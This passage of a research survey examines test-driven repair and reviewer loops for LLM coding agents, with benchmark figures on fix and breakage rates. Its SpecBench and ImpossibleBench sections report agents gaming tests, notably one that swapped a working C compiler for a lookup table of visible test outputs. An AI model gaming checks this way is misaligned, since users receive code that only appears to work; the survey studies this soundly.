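Under the stricter review, the system's overall pass rate fell from 88.7% to 71.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 94.6% to 86.3% with Kimi K2.7 Code. The round-by-round curves use the lenient check, so some of the later gains are probably false passes. The reviewer was a language model, so the stricter pass rates are estimates.

### What makes a failure message useful

If wrong answers are hard to fix because error messages contain too little information, more informative messages should help. The PGS system of He and colleagues checks general properties of the answer instead of relying only on example outputs. For a program that finds a number's prime factors, one such check multiplies the returned factors and compares the product with the original number, which doesn't require knowing the correct factors in advance. If the input is 4 and the program returns only 2, PGS can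 report that the product is 2 but should be 4.

Repair driven by test failures works because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. On 100 contest problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 63% but verified 87% correctly. On the hard problems, it solved 32.4% and verified 76.5% correctly. Discarding checks that contradicted the public examples raised the share verified correctly across all 100 problems to 93%.

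He and colleagues also tested whether describing the same failure differently affects repair. One model's pass rate on hard contest problems was 28.1% before repair. It rose to 32.0% when the model saw the input, the expected output and its own output, and to 36.2% when the message described the same failure as a broken property. This is fairly direct evidence that stating a general rule helps a model more than giving it another example.

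When a program fails on several inputs, PGS shows the model the one with the fewest tokens. Across three models, showing the shortest failing input added an average of 13.2 points on easy contest problems, compared with 9.1 for the longest. On hard problems, the gains were 4.0 and 2.2 points. The choice hardly mattered on MBPP (7.6 against 7.2), perhaps because its inputs are already short. Picking the shortest input takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth doing even where the gain is small.

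The full system generates five properties and 64 test inputs in each round. On HumanEval programs that had failed the hidden tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 23.1% with an ordinary test-driven loop and 53.8% with PGS. When He and colleagues gave the model feedback from the hidden tests, it fixed 76.9%. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1-32B fixed 17.4% with the ordinary loop and only 40.8% with hidden-test feedback. Better messages can therefore help a model fix many of the programs that poor tests leave broken, but on hard problems the model often can't find the repair even with feedback from the hidden tests.

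A PGS round uses about 1.6 times as many tokens as a round of Self-Edit, a simple loop, but two rounds of PGS gave better results than five of Self-Edit and used fewer tokens in total. With Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model tested, PGS solved 75.5% of LiveCodeBench, a fairly modest improvement over the 72.8% solved by Self-Debug, a good existing loop. Tasks without clear rules for a correct answer will probably benefit less from PGS.

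Tarshish and colleagues also rework the feedback, but more cheaply, because their method needs no model call. They use fixed rules to turn each test log into a short report with the failed test, the type of error, the expected and actual values, and a suggested action. They did not compare these reports with raw logs, so it isn't clear how much of their 17.4-point gain comes from the format.

### Tests the model writes itself

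When no tests exist, the model can write its own, but wrong programs can pass them, as Reflexion's results on MBPP showed, perhaps because the tests reflect the model's own misunderstanding of the task. The model may also get an expected output wrong, so that a correct program fails.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured how often four models from 2024 wrote correct tests, in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. Each model wrote ten tests per problem. On HumanEval and MBPP, 77% to 90% of the expected outputs were correct, but only 44% to 59% of the sets of tests were entirely correct.

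These errors matter more when the first drafts are good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drafts solved 146 of HumanEval's 164 problems (89.0%) under the stricter HumanEval+ tests, and about 43% of its test sets contained a wrong expected output. If faulty tests were equally common for correct and incorrect drafts, about 63 correct programs would fail their own tests, compared with at most 18 incorrect ones. More than three-quarters of the failures would then come from working code, which the loop would send back to the model for repair.

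The results fit this reasoning. After two repairs with full details of the failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on HumanEval+ fell from 89.0% to 79.3%. With the benchmark's own tests as feedback, it rose to 94.5%. Telling the model only that its program had failed lowered the rate less, to 86.6%, probably because the model had no wrong expected output to match.

On harder contest problems, more of the drafts are wrong, so a test failure is more likely to indicate a real error in the code. GPT-4o's pass rate on these problems rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when its only feedback was whether the tests passed or failed. The other three models did not improve.

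Chen, Tao and colleagues found that self-written tests are safer to use without their expected outputs. They ran the program on the test inputs and showed the model how the variables changed at each step. This raised all four models' scores on the contest problems, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points after two rounds. Newer models presumably write better tests, but their first drafts are also better, so false alarms could still outnumber the real bugs the tests catch on easy tasks.

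The same weakness appears in real repositories. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) took patches for 449 issues and had a model write a test for each issue. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those failed the hidden tests. A repair loop then worked on the other 220 patches for up to 15 rounds each. It got 22 to pass the generated tests, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests. The other eight passed both, but one of those issues was already solved before the loop, and the loop broke two solved issues, so the net gain was five.

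One of the failures involved Django, a framework for building websites. The issue was a request to display stored data as valid JSON, a common text format. The generated test covered one simple value. The repaired patch handled that value and similar ones but failed on data that can't be written as JSON, which the hidden test included.

When the model could not see the generated test and was told only whether it passed, 13 of the 18 patches it repaired were still wrong. Giving the loop the real hidden tests raised the number of solved issues only from 229 to 243, and 13 patches passed those tests but broke something else. The models are old, so newer ones would probably gain more from the same feedback.

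The hidden tests also make mistakes, accepting some faulty patches and rejecting some valid ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.78% of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to look for tests that require details missing from the task description, and the models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Some of the 14 "wrong" repairs may therefore be acceptable, and some of the "correct" ones may contain bugs. These errors make a gain of five issues very uncertain, though nothing suggests that the true gain is large.

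Agents often write tests without being told to. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that several strong models do this on SWE-bench Verified, and warns that a test that expects the wrong result can misdirect the repair.

### Passing visible tests without solving the task

Even correct tests cover only part of what the user wants, and a loop that stops when the tests pass gives the model no reason to handle the rest. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. The written specification required the combinations, and a reference program passed both sets of tests for every task.

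The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but often failed the hidden ones. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its query types worked separately but not together.

The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up those outputs instead of compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The loop kept the lookup table because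 it scored higher on the visible tests, which shows that a rule for keeping the best-scoring version can discard the better program.

Extra rounds did not reliably close the gap, which persisted throughout the runs. In several settings, the largest gaps widened as the agents continued. With more rounds, the agents had more time to improve the program but also to add narrow fixes for individual tests.

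Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", or raising a score without achieving its purpose. This label is too broad, because the hidden tests are harder by design and an honest attempt can fail them. When they inspected the code, deliberate tricks were rare and poorly connected features were much more common. *OWE-Bench* (2026) uses a better control on a building-design task, comparing the agents' gap with that of the best known designs on the same tests. The agents' gap was 0.107 reward points larger, and building size accounted for about half of that difference.

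Agents also fit code to tests in less obvious ways during ordinary repairs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent working on Carbon, a date library. The agent noticed that the visible tests set certain conversion factors to their default values and expected a particular result, so it added a branch that checked for non-default factors. The patch might work in other situations, but the agent had based its logic more on the tests than on the problem.

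In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, but in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where only a cheating program could pass the tests, stronger models generally cheated more. Both results can be true because a stronger model is more likely to solve a feasible task honestly, but also better at finding a way around the tests when no honest solution will pass. A loop that requires the code to pass a faulty test leaves the model with no honest way to pass.

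Adding visible tests helps only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Keeping some tests out of the loop and running them once at the end is a more dependable precaution. It shows whether the extra rounds improved the program or only raised its score on the visible tests, though it doesn't improve the code itself.

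## One review pass without running the code

Sometimes a tool can't usefully run a draft because there are no tests or the program needs a database or device that the tool can't reach. A reviewer model can then only read the code and return it unchanged or revised. Without a test result, nothing in the loop shows whether a revision improved the code. The review may fix a wrong draft or break a correct one, and its value depends on how often it does each.

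### Fixes and breakages

Suppose a model writes 100 drafts and 70 of them are correct. A reviewer repairs half of the 30 wrong drafts and spoils a tenth of the 70 correct ones, so it gains 15, loses seven and leaves 78 correct. If 90 of the 100 drafts are correct to begin with, the same reviewer gains five, loses nine and leaves 86. Its rates of repairing and spoiling drafts haven't changed, but the review now does net harm because fewer drafts are wrong and more are correct.

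In symbols, let p be the share of drafts that are correct, f the fix rate (the share of wrong drafts that the review makes correct) and b the breakage rate (the share of correct drafts that the review makes wrong). After the review, p(1 − b) of the programs are drafts that were correct and stayed correct, and (1 − p)f are repaired ones. Together they make

p + (1 − p)f − pb.

The pass helps only if the repairs outnumber the breakages, so (1 − p)f must be larger than pb. Rearranging gives the condition

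p < f/(f + b).

For the reviewer above, f is 0.5 and b is 0.1, so the break-even point is 0.5/0.6, or about 83% correct drafts.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) already measured separately how often models keep a right answer and how often they correct a wrong one. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculated how much harder it becomes for review to improve accuracy as drafts get better. At 75% draft accuracy, the share of wrong drafts a reviewer fixes has to be more than three times the share of correct drafts it breaks. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times as high, so a reviewer that breaks more than one in 19 correct drafts can't improve accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

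*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if f and b stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards the break-even point, f/(f + b), wherever it starts. One pass normally moves accuracy part of the way there, up or down.

Even when most drafts are wrong, review can fail to fix any of them. In *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026), two current models reviewed each other's patches for GitHub issues. Hidden tests failed 36 of the 40 drafts, and review fixed none of the 36, though most of the prompts contained only the issue's title.

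### Claude and Codex as reviewers

The contest-problem experiment by Xiang and colleagues is the best test of the two effects on code. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote Python solutions to medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems that appeared after both models' training ended. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, and was told to look for bugs, wrong logic, missing edge cases and inefficiencies by reading alone. It had to return a complete program, which could be the unchanged draft. Both models used a high reasoning setting, and the analysis covers only the 116 problems on which all six arrangements produced a valid program.

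| Writer | Reviewer | Solved | Pass rate | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 | 91.4% | – | – | $0.226 | 86.2 s |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.389 | 135.8 s |
| Claude | Codex | 96 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.382 | 118.0 s |
| Codex | None | 83 | 71.6% | – | – | $0.190 | 38.5 s |
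| Codex | Codex | 98 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.312 | 67.9 s |
| Codex | Claude | 104 | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.443 | 112.4 s |

Codex's drafts, for example, got 28.4% of the problems wrong. Claude's review fixed 78.8% of those, which added 22.4 percentage points to the share solved correctly. Claude also broke 6.0% of the 71.6% that Codex had got right, which took away 4.3 points and left a net gain of 18.1 points. The same calculation for all four reviews gives the following.

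| Review | Fix rate f | Breakage rate b | Break-even f/(f + b) | Draft accuracy p | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Codex's drafts | 78.8% | 6.0% | 92.9% | 71.6% | +18.1 |
| Codex on its own drafts | 63.6% | 7.2% | 89.8% | 71.6% | +12.9 |
| Codex on Claude's drafts | 30.0% | 12.3% | 71.0% | 91.4% | −8.6 |
| Claude on its own drafts | 30.0% | 2.8% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 0 |

Codex's drafts were far below both reviewers' break-even points, so both reviews helped. Claude's drafts were about 20 points above the break-even point for Codex's review, so that review made them worse.

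The fix rates on Claude's drafts are based on only ten failures. Three fixes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. Even at a 65% fix rate, Codex's review of Claude's drafts would still be a net loss if the breakage rate was as measured, because the break-even point would be only 84%. But the breakage rate is uncertain too, and the measured loss is only just statistically significant. For Claude's review of its own drafts, the break-even point could be anywhere from 70% to 96%, so the experiment can't show whether that review helps a little, hurts a little or does nothing.

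The fix and break rates also depend on whose drafts are being reviewed. Codex fixed 64% of its own failures but only 30% of Claude's, and it broke a larger share of Claude's correct drafts than of its own. Applying Codex's rates on its own drafts to Claude's drafts would have predicted a loss of 1.1 points, but the actual loss was 8.6. Similarly, Claude's rates on Codex's drafts predict that Claude would gain 1.3 points from reviewing its own drafts, but that gain didn't appear.

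One likely reason is that the problems a strong writer gets wrong are harder for any reviewer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. In its maths tests, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. A slip is easier for a reviewer to catch than a wrong approach.

### What the review bought

Codex's review of its own drafts added 12 cents per task and solved 15 more tasks, at about 94 cents per additional solved task. Claude's review of Codex's drafts cost about $1.40 per additional solved task. It solved six more tasks than Codex's review, at an extra cost of about $2.53 each, and took 45 seconds longer per task.

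Claude's review of its own drafts cost about $19 over the whole set and didn't increase the number of solved tasks. Codex's review of Claude's drafts cost about $18 and reduced that number by ten.

Claude alone also beat the best arrangement that started from Codex's drafts, solving 91.4% of the tasks at $0.226 each, compared with 89.7% at $0.443 for Codex with Claude's review. Replacing Codex with Claude as the writer costs about 18 cents per additional solved task.

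*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a smaller experiment, also found little benefit from reviewing Claude's drafts. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a different selection of 105 LiveCodeBench tasks. The first drafts passed 77% of the time, and the pass rate was still 77% after the model criticised its own code or a separate call reviewed it. Since 23% of the drafts failed, high draft accuracy can't fully explain the lack of improvement. The published totals don't show whether the reviews changed almost nothing or broke as much code as they fixed.

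### How a review breaks a working program

Xiang and colleagues read some of the changed programs. In one helpful review, Codex restored some values that its own draft had wrongly deleted from a data structure and left the rest of the program unchanged. In a harmful one, Codex replaced Claude's working method for finding a running median with one that failed. The researchers suggest that good reviews differ from bad ones in making small repairs instead of starting again.

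This is plausible, but they didn't count rewrites, and it doesn't fit one of their own examples, in which Codex broke its own program by deleting a single check that protected an edge case. In one of the "fixes", Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring script from reading the code.

The prompt may have led to unnecessary changes because it required a final program every time and had no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing. Xiang and colleagues propose adding such a step but haven't tested it.

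Extra material in the prompt can make a model break more working programs when it revises them. Reitich had a small model, Llama 3.2, revise 357 of its own MBPP programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them (7.8%), and 100 (28.0%) when the prompt also included material written by another model, Mistral. The models are weak by current standards, but the comparison is fair because the programs, instructions and tests were the same both times.

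### Why reviewers reject correct code

A reviewer that breaks a correct program has usually made two mistakes, first deciding that the program needs changing and then writing a wrong version. Jin and Chen (2026) measured the first mistake in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They took more than 700 short Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of classic algorithms with known bugs), each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models read one program at a time and judged whether it met the written requirement.

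Each model received three prompts. The shortest required a yes or no, the second also required an explanation, and the longest required a verdict, an explanation and corrected code. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
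| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Asking for an explanation had mixed effects, but all five models made more false rejections with the longest prompt than with the shortest on both benchmarks. The longest prompt also caught more bugs, but too few to make up for the extra false rejections. On MBPP, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 19 buggy programs with the shortest prompt and almost none with the longest, while its false rejections rose from 184 to 451.

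The stated reasons were mostly about the code's behaviour and rarely about its style. Of 4,190 explanations for false rejections, 48.2% were claims of a flaw in the logic, often without an input that would show it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13.2% on a nonexistent boundary error, and 11.7% on a misreading of the description. Many of these claims would be harder to make if the reviewer had to give a failing input or point to the requirement that the code violates.

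A correct rejection can also come with a wrong explanation. When GPT-4o rightly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, it described the symptom correctly in 98.2% of cases but the type of bug in only 59.1%. These errors probably lower the fix rate, since a repair based on the wrong cause may not work.

Some of the rejections counted as false may be fair. Short task descriptions can be ambiguous, and a model that reads one differently from the benchmark's author will reject the official solution. A false rejection also does less damage than a breakage, because the rewritten program may still be correct. This difference helps explain why models can reject a quarter or more of correct programs in this study while the reviewers in the Claude and Codex experiment broke only 3% to 12%, although the models and tasks also differ.

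Jin and Chen then tried a filter that runs both the original program and the proposed fix. If the original passes and the fix performs no better, the filter overturns the rejection. Across the five models, the average false-rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though in most cases slightly more buggy programs were accepted. But the filter relies partly on the benchmark's own tests, and anyone who has those could have run them on the draft without a review.

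### Newer reviewers and the order of the answer

False rejection is still the main problem for many newer models, but no longer for the best ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. Their false-rejection rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for the older GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.4 at 28.9%.

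The difference matters most when most drafts are correct. If 90 of 100 drafts are correct, then at these rates GPT-5.4 would reject about 26 of them, along with almost all of the ten wrong ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 would reject just as many wrong drafts but only about two correct ones. A team choosing a reviewer should therefore test it on code known to work as well as on code with bugs.

Mahmud's results also suggest why asking for an explanation helped so little in the Python study. By default, the models gave a verdict before a reason. In 15 responses, the reason contradicted the verdict. One model marked a circuit correct and then explained that the circuit computed the wrong function.

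Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 points in three models that normally give short answers. Telling them to trace the circuit step by step after the verdict tripled the length of the output and didn't help. Asking for the step-by-step trace before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Jin and Chen's longest prompt also asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to affect it. Models that already reason at length before answering changed little, so reordering their answers is probably not worth much effort.

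Asking the same model several times is a worse use of tokens. Mahmud took a majority vote over five answers from each of three models, and accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. All five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, so the errors were consistent and voting couldn't remove them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examines the separate question of whether a different model or a fresh session of the same one finds different errors.

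Bugs planted for a test can make a reviewer look safer than it is. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both real and planted bugs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by language models and nine of 504 planted ones. Jin and Chen's HumanEval bugs were also planted, so the models they tested might accept more faulty code in real use.

### Self-correction in 2023 and now

Doubts about this kind of review go back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which models reviewed and revised their own answers to maths and general-knowledge questions without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only slightly on the same kind of problem, but dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round on a multiple-choice test of common sense.

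Earlier papers had reported gains on these tasks. Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to loops that used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer. GPT-4's score on the maths problems rose to 97.5% with that help. They concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge whether their own answers were right, and that asking for a review could lead a model to abandon a good answer.

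In Reitich's recount, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 maths problems right at first, leaving only nine to fix. After one round of review it had 183 right, a net loss of eight. It must have changed between eight and 17 correct answers to wrong ones, depending on how many of the nine it fixed.

Huang and colleagues also traced one reported gain from revision to a poor first prompt. Self-Refine had reported a large improvement from revision on a task where a model had to write text using a given list of concepts. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements fully in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. An evaluation of code review should likewise give the model writing the code every requirement that the reviewer gets.

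*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models often gain from reviewing their own answers, especially when an answer is easy to check, so the "cannot" in the earlier paper's title no longer holds in general. On logic puzzles where the model can test a proposed solution against each condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed 12.8% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.3% from right to wrong.

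Gains are still far from universal. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models and found that self-revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on school maths. On the reading questions, prompts that pushed harder for a change led to more new errors than corrections, and a neutral prompt did the least damage.

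Neither study included programming tasks. Code is probably between the puzzles and the multiple-choice questions in how easy it is to check, because a reader can follow a program line by line but easily miss a case. Kadam's re-test of current models found that almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ scores of the two models with the best first drafts. On contest problems published after the models were trained, no technique made a clear difference to correctness.

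Codex gained 12.9 points from reading its own code, which is the strongest evidence here that self-review can work without tests. Xiang and colleagues suspect the review helped because Codex had checked less the first time, since it spent 38.5 seconds on a draft and Claude spent 86.2. If they are right, a higher reasoning setting for the first draft might achieve the same gain without a review, but they tested only one setting.

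## Separate reviewer agents and dialogue between agents

Some tools replace the single review pass with a conversation between two agents. A programmer agent writes the code and a reviewer agent comments on it. The programmer then revises the code, and the exchange continues until the reviewer has no more objections or the tool reaches its limit on rounds. Both agents are often the same language model with different instructions.

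The reviewer can differ from the programmer in conversation history, instructions, underlying model or available evidence. Most systems change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

### What ChatDev's review stage achieved

ChatDev, from 2023, gives each subtask to a pair of agents, one that gives instructions and one that responds with a design or code. In the review stage, the reviewer reads the program and points out faults, such as an endless loop, and the programmer sends back a new version. In the testing stage, a tester passes on the errors from running the program in Python. Before answering, the programmer may ask for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a library. Only the finished result of each stage goes on to the next, so later agents don't have to read every earlier message.

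Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev with GPT-3.5 on program descriptions from a collection of 1,200. They measured executability, completeness (the share of programs without placeholder code) and consistency (a computed similarity in meaning between the request and the code), then multiplied the three to get a quality score. They also stopped ChatDev after each stage and tried it without some of its features.

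| System or variant | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer (one agent) | 50.2% | 35.8% | 0.789 | 0.142 |
| MetaGPT | 48.3% | 41.5% | 0.760 | 0.152 |
| ChatDev, stopped after first coding | 41.0% | 77.0% | 0.796 | 0.251 |
| ChatDev, stopped after code completion | 62.5% | 74.0% | 0.798 | 0.369 |
| ChatDev, stopped after review | 57.5% | 81.0% | 0.798 | 0.372 |
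| ChatDev, all stages | 56.0% | 88.0% | 0.802 | 0.395 |
| All stages, no clarifying questions | 47.0% | 84.0% | 0.798 | 0.309 |
| All stages, no role descriptions | 54.0% | 58.0% | 0.739 | 0.221 |

MetaGPT also divides the work among agents with different roles, but its agents follow fixed instructions written by human experts. It used about 28% more tokens than ChatDev and scored little better than the single agent, so having several agents was not enough by itself.

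ChatDev's first drafts ran 77% of the time, about twice as often as either rival's finished programs. Most of its lead in executability therefore came from how the agents designed and wrote the first version. Review raised executability from 74% to 81%, but more programs contained placeholders afterwards, so the quality score rose by less than 0.003. Testing raised executability by another seven points and the quality score by about 0.024.

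Code completion supplied 82% of the improvement in quality after the initial coding, testing 16% and review 2%. Yet review used the most tokens when other researchers later measured ChatDev on GPT-5. The comparison slightly understates what review can contribute, because a reviewer may also correct wrong behaviour, which none of the three quality measures captures. Qian and colleagues gave no margins of error for the shortened versions.

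The agents' conversations help explain why testing did better. About a third of the reviewer's suggestions (34.85%) concerned methods that the programmer had not implemented. In testing, 45.76% of the errors were missing modules, while undefined names and failed imports each made up 15.25%. Running the program exposes a missing module immediately, so there is little reason to spend money on a model to look for one.

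Over successive review rounds, the reviewer more often had no further suggestions, although some revisions replaced one issue with another. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that the software was improving. This is weak evidence, since a reviewer can run out of comments while faults remain. The testing rounds are more convincing because their results came from running the program in an interpreter. Most errors persisted from one round to the next, but a program that ran successfully seldom failed in a later round.

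Removing the role descriptions from ChatDev's agents hurt its results more than stopping after the first draft did, even though two agents still discussed the code. Without the descriptions, the reviewer's comments became too general to act on, and the programmer wrote only command-line programs because it had no instruction to prefer a graphical interface. This suggests that ChatDev benefited more from specific instructions, which a single agent could also receive, than from having two agents.

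### A fresh conversation or a different model

A reviewer that shares the programmer's conversation has read the reasoning behind the code and may be biased in the code's favor. Starting a new conversation removes that reasoning. Using a different model might also help, because models trained differently could miss different problems. Song Tae-Eun tested both ideas in *When Does a Second Model Help?*.

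Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Each of ten review arrangements ran 90 times, for a total of 900 sessions. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the 150 planted errors by location and keywords.

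The main score was F1, which combines the share of comments that matched a planted error with the share of planted errors found. Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the piece. The difference was not statistically significant. The two setups also differed in whether the reviewer could see the original request, so even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the fresh session.

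Before the analysis, Song excluded a run of 30 same-session reviews in which 92% of the reviewer's comments appeared word for word in the script that saved the results. Those comments may not have been genuine model output. With this run included, the same-session score drops to 24.5% and a fresh session appears four points better, so much of the apparent benefit of a fresh session came from doubtful data. The remaining same-model records have no raw output to check them against. Song also excluded 14 reviews by other models that crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output.

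Asking Claude for a second review in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%, significantly below that of a fresh session. In an earlier report, Song found that a second round raised false positives by 62% without finding more of the errors. The 21.7% score exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the second prompt told Claude to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, and a reviewer that follows this instruction will leave out errors it has already found. But the extra false positives are still harmful, especially if an agent acts on them.

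Replacing Claude with a different model made no clear difference either. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, which was not significantly above Claude's fresh review, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% with the same information as GPT-5.4. About 9% of the other models' false positives were of a distinctive kind that seemed to come from gaps in the models' knowledge. Most of these were comments that a feature or tool did not exist.

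Combining reviews from two models looked more promising. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share only to 58.0%.

The gain from mixing models may simply reflect a stronger reviewer. On the 29 pieces for which all the sessions worked, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be chance. In the Claude and Codex experiment, too, the stronger model was the better reviewer, whichever model had written the code. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because the matching program looked for Korean keywords and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh reviews in English in the run used for this comparison.

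The results for code alone give less reason to pay for a second model. On the ten Python pieces, Claude's fresh review had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%. The benefit of mixing models may therefore come mainly from the text. This result is tentative because each group had only ten pieces, but it gives a team reason to test a mixed pair on its own code before paying for one.

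### Teams of specialised reviewers

Some systems give each reviewer a speciality. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Jiawei Li, Hoa Khanh Dam and Iftekhar Ahmed compared such teams with single agents on 328 proposed changes to Java programs. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini.

One of the teams was Hydra Reviewer, which has 18 agents, one for each aspect of code quality, such as naming, performance and security. Each agent writes a comment, checks that it is on topic and removes irrelevant parts, and a final call merges the results. The single-agent version puts all 18 sets of instructions into one prompt. The researchers also built a team in which each agent had one specialised analysis tool and could hand the review over to another agent. The corresponding single agent had all the tools.

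| Reviewer | Tokens per review | Accurate reviews | Partly accurate reviews | Reviews that ask for an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra Reviewer, 18 specialists | 47,222 | 48.6% | 21.0% | 89.3% |
| One agent with the merged prompt | 1,610 | 55.8% | 15.4% | 94.7% |
| Team with tools | 35,031 | 74.9% | 11.0% | 79.6% |
| One agent with all the tools | 3,667 | 63.6% | 25.7% | 97.8% |

Hydra Reviewer used about 29 times as many tokens as the single agent with the merged prompt, and its reviews were less accurate, less clear and less relevant. Code that another system revised using Hydra Reviewer's comments also had more logic errors, with an average of 1.64 compared with 0.94 for code revised using the single agent's comments.

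The team with tools had one advantage over the corresponding single agent, which was that its reviews were fully accurate more often (74.9% against 63.6%). However, about a fifth of its reviews didn't ask for any improvement, and it used almost ten times as many tokens. The single agent could also combine the results of several tools, which no member of the team could do alone.

Language models did the scoring, and nobody ran tests on the revised code. The models' counts of code problems correlated only moderately with those of two experienced programmers (0.40 to 0.68, depending on the type of problem). GPT-4o-mini is also far behind current models, but newer models handle long instructions better, so they probably have even less need to divide a review among 18 agents. These results don't rule out every kind of team, but anyone proposing the more expensive design should have to show that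 it is worth the extra cost.

### Ten models judging finished code

A reviewer agent in a loop has to decide whether to accept the programmer's work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this decision in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They first gave ten coding agents 280 series of 20 requests, based on the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began in a new conversation and built on the code the previous one had left. Hidden tests, mostly the projects' own, determined whether each request had succeeded. On average, the agents completed 51% of the series.

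For the review experiment, the researchers took 109 faulty changes from each of the ten models, all submitted as finished. They paired each with a correct change the same model had made for the same request in another attempt. The ten models then reviewed all 1,090 pairs, one program at a time, without knowing which model had written it. A reviewer could write and run its own tests and use up to 60 model calls per program.

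| Reviewer | Faulty code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
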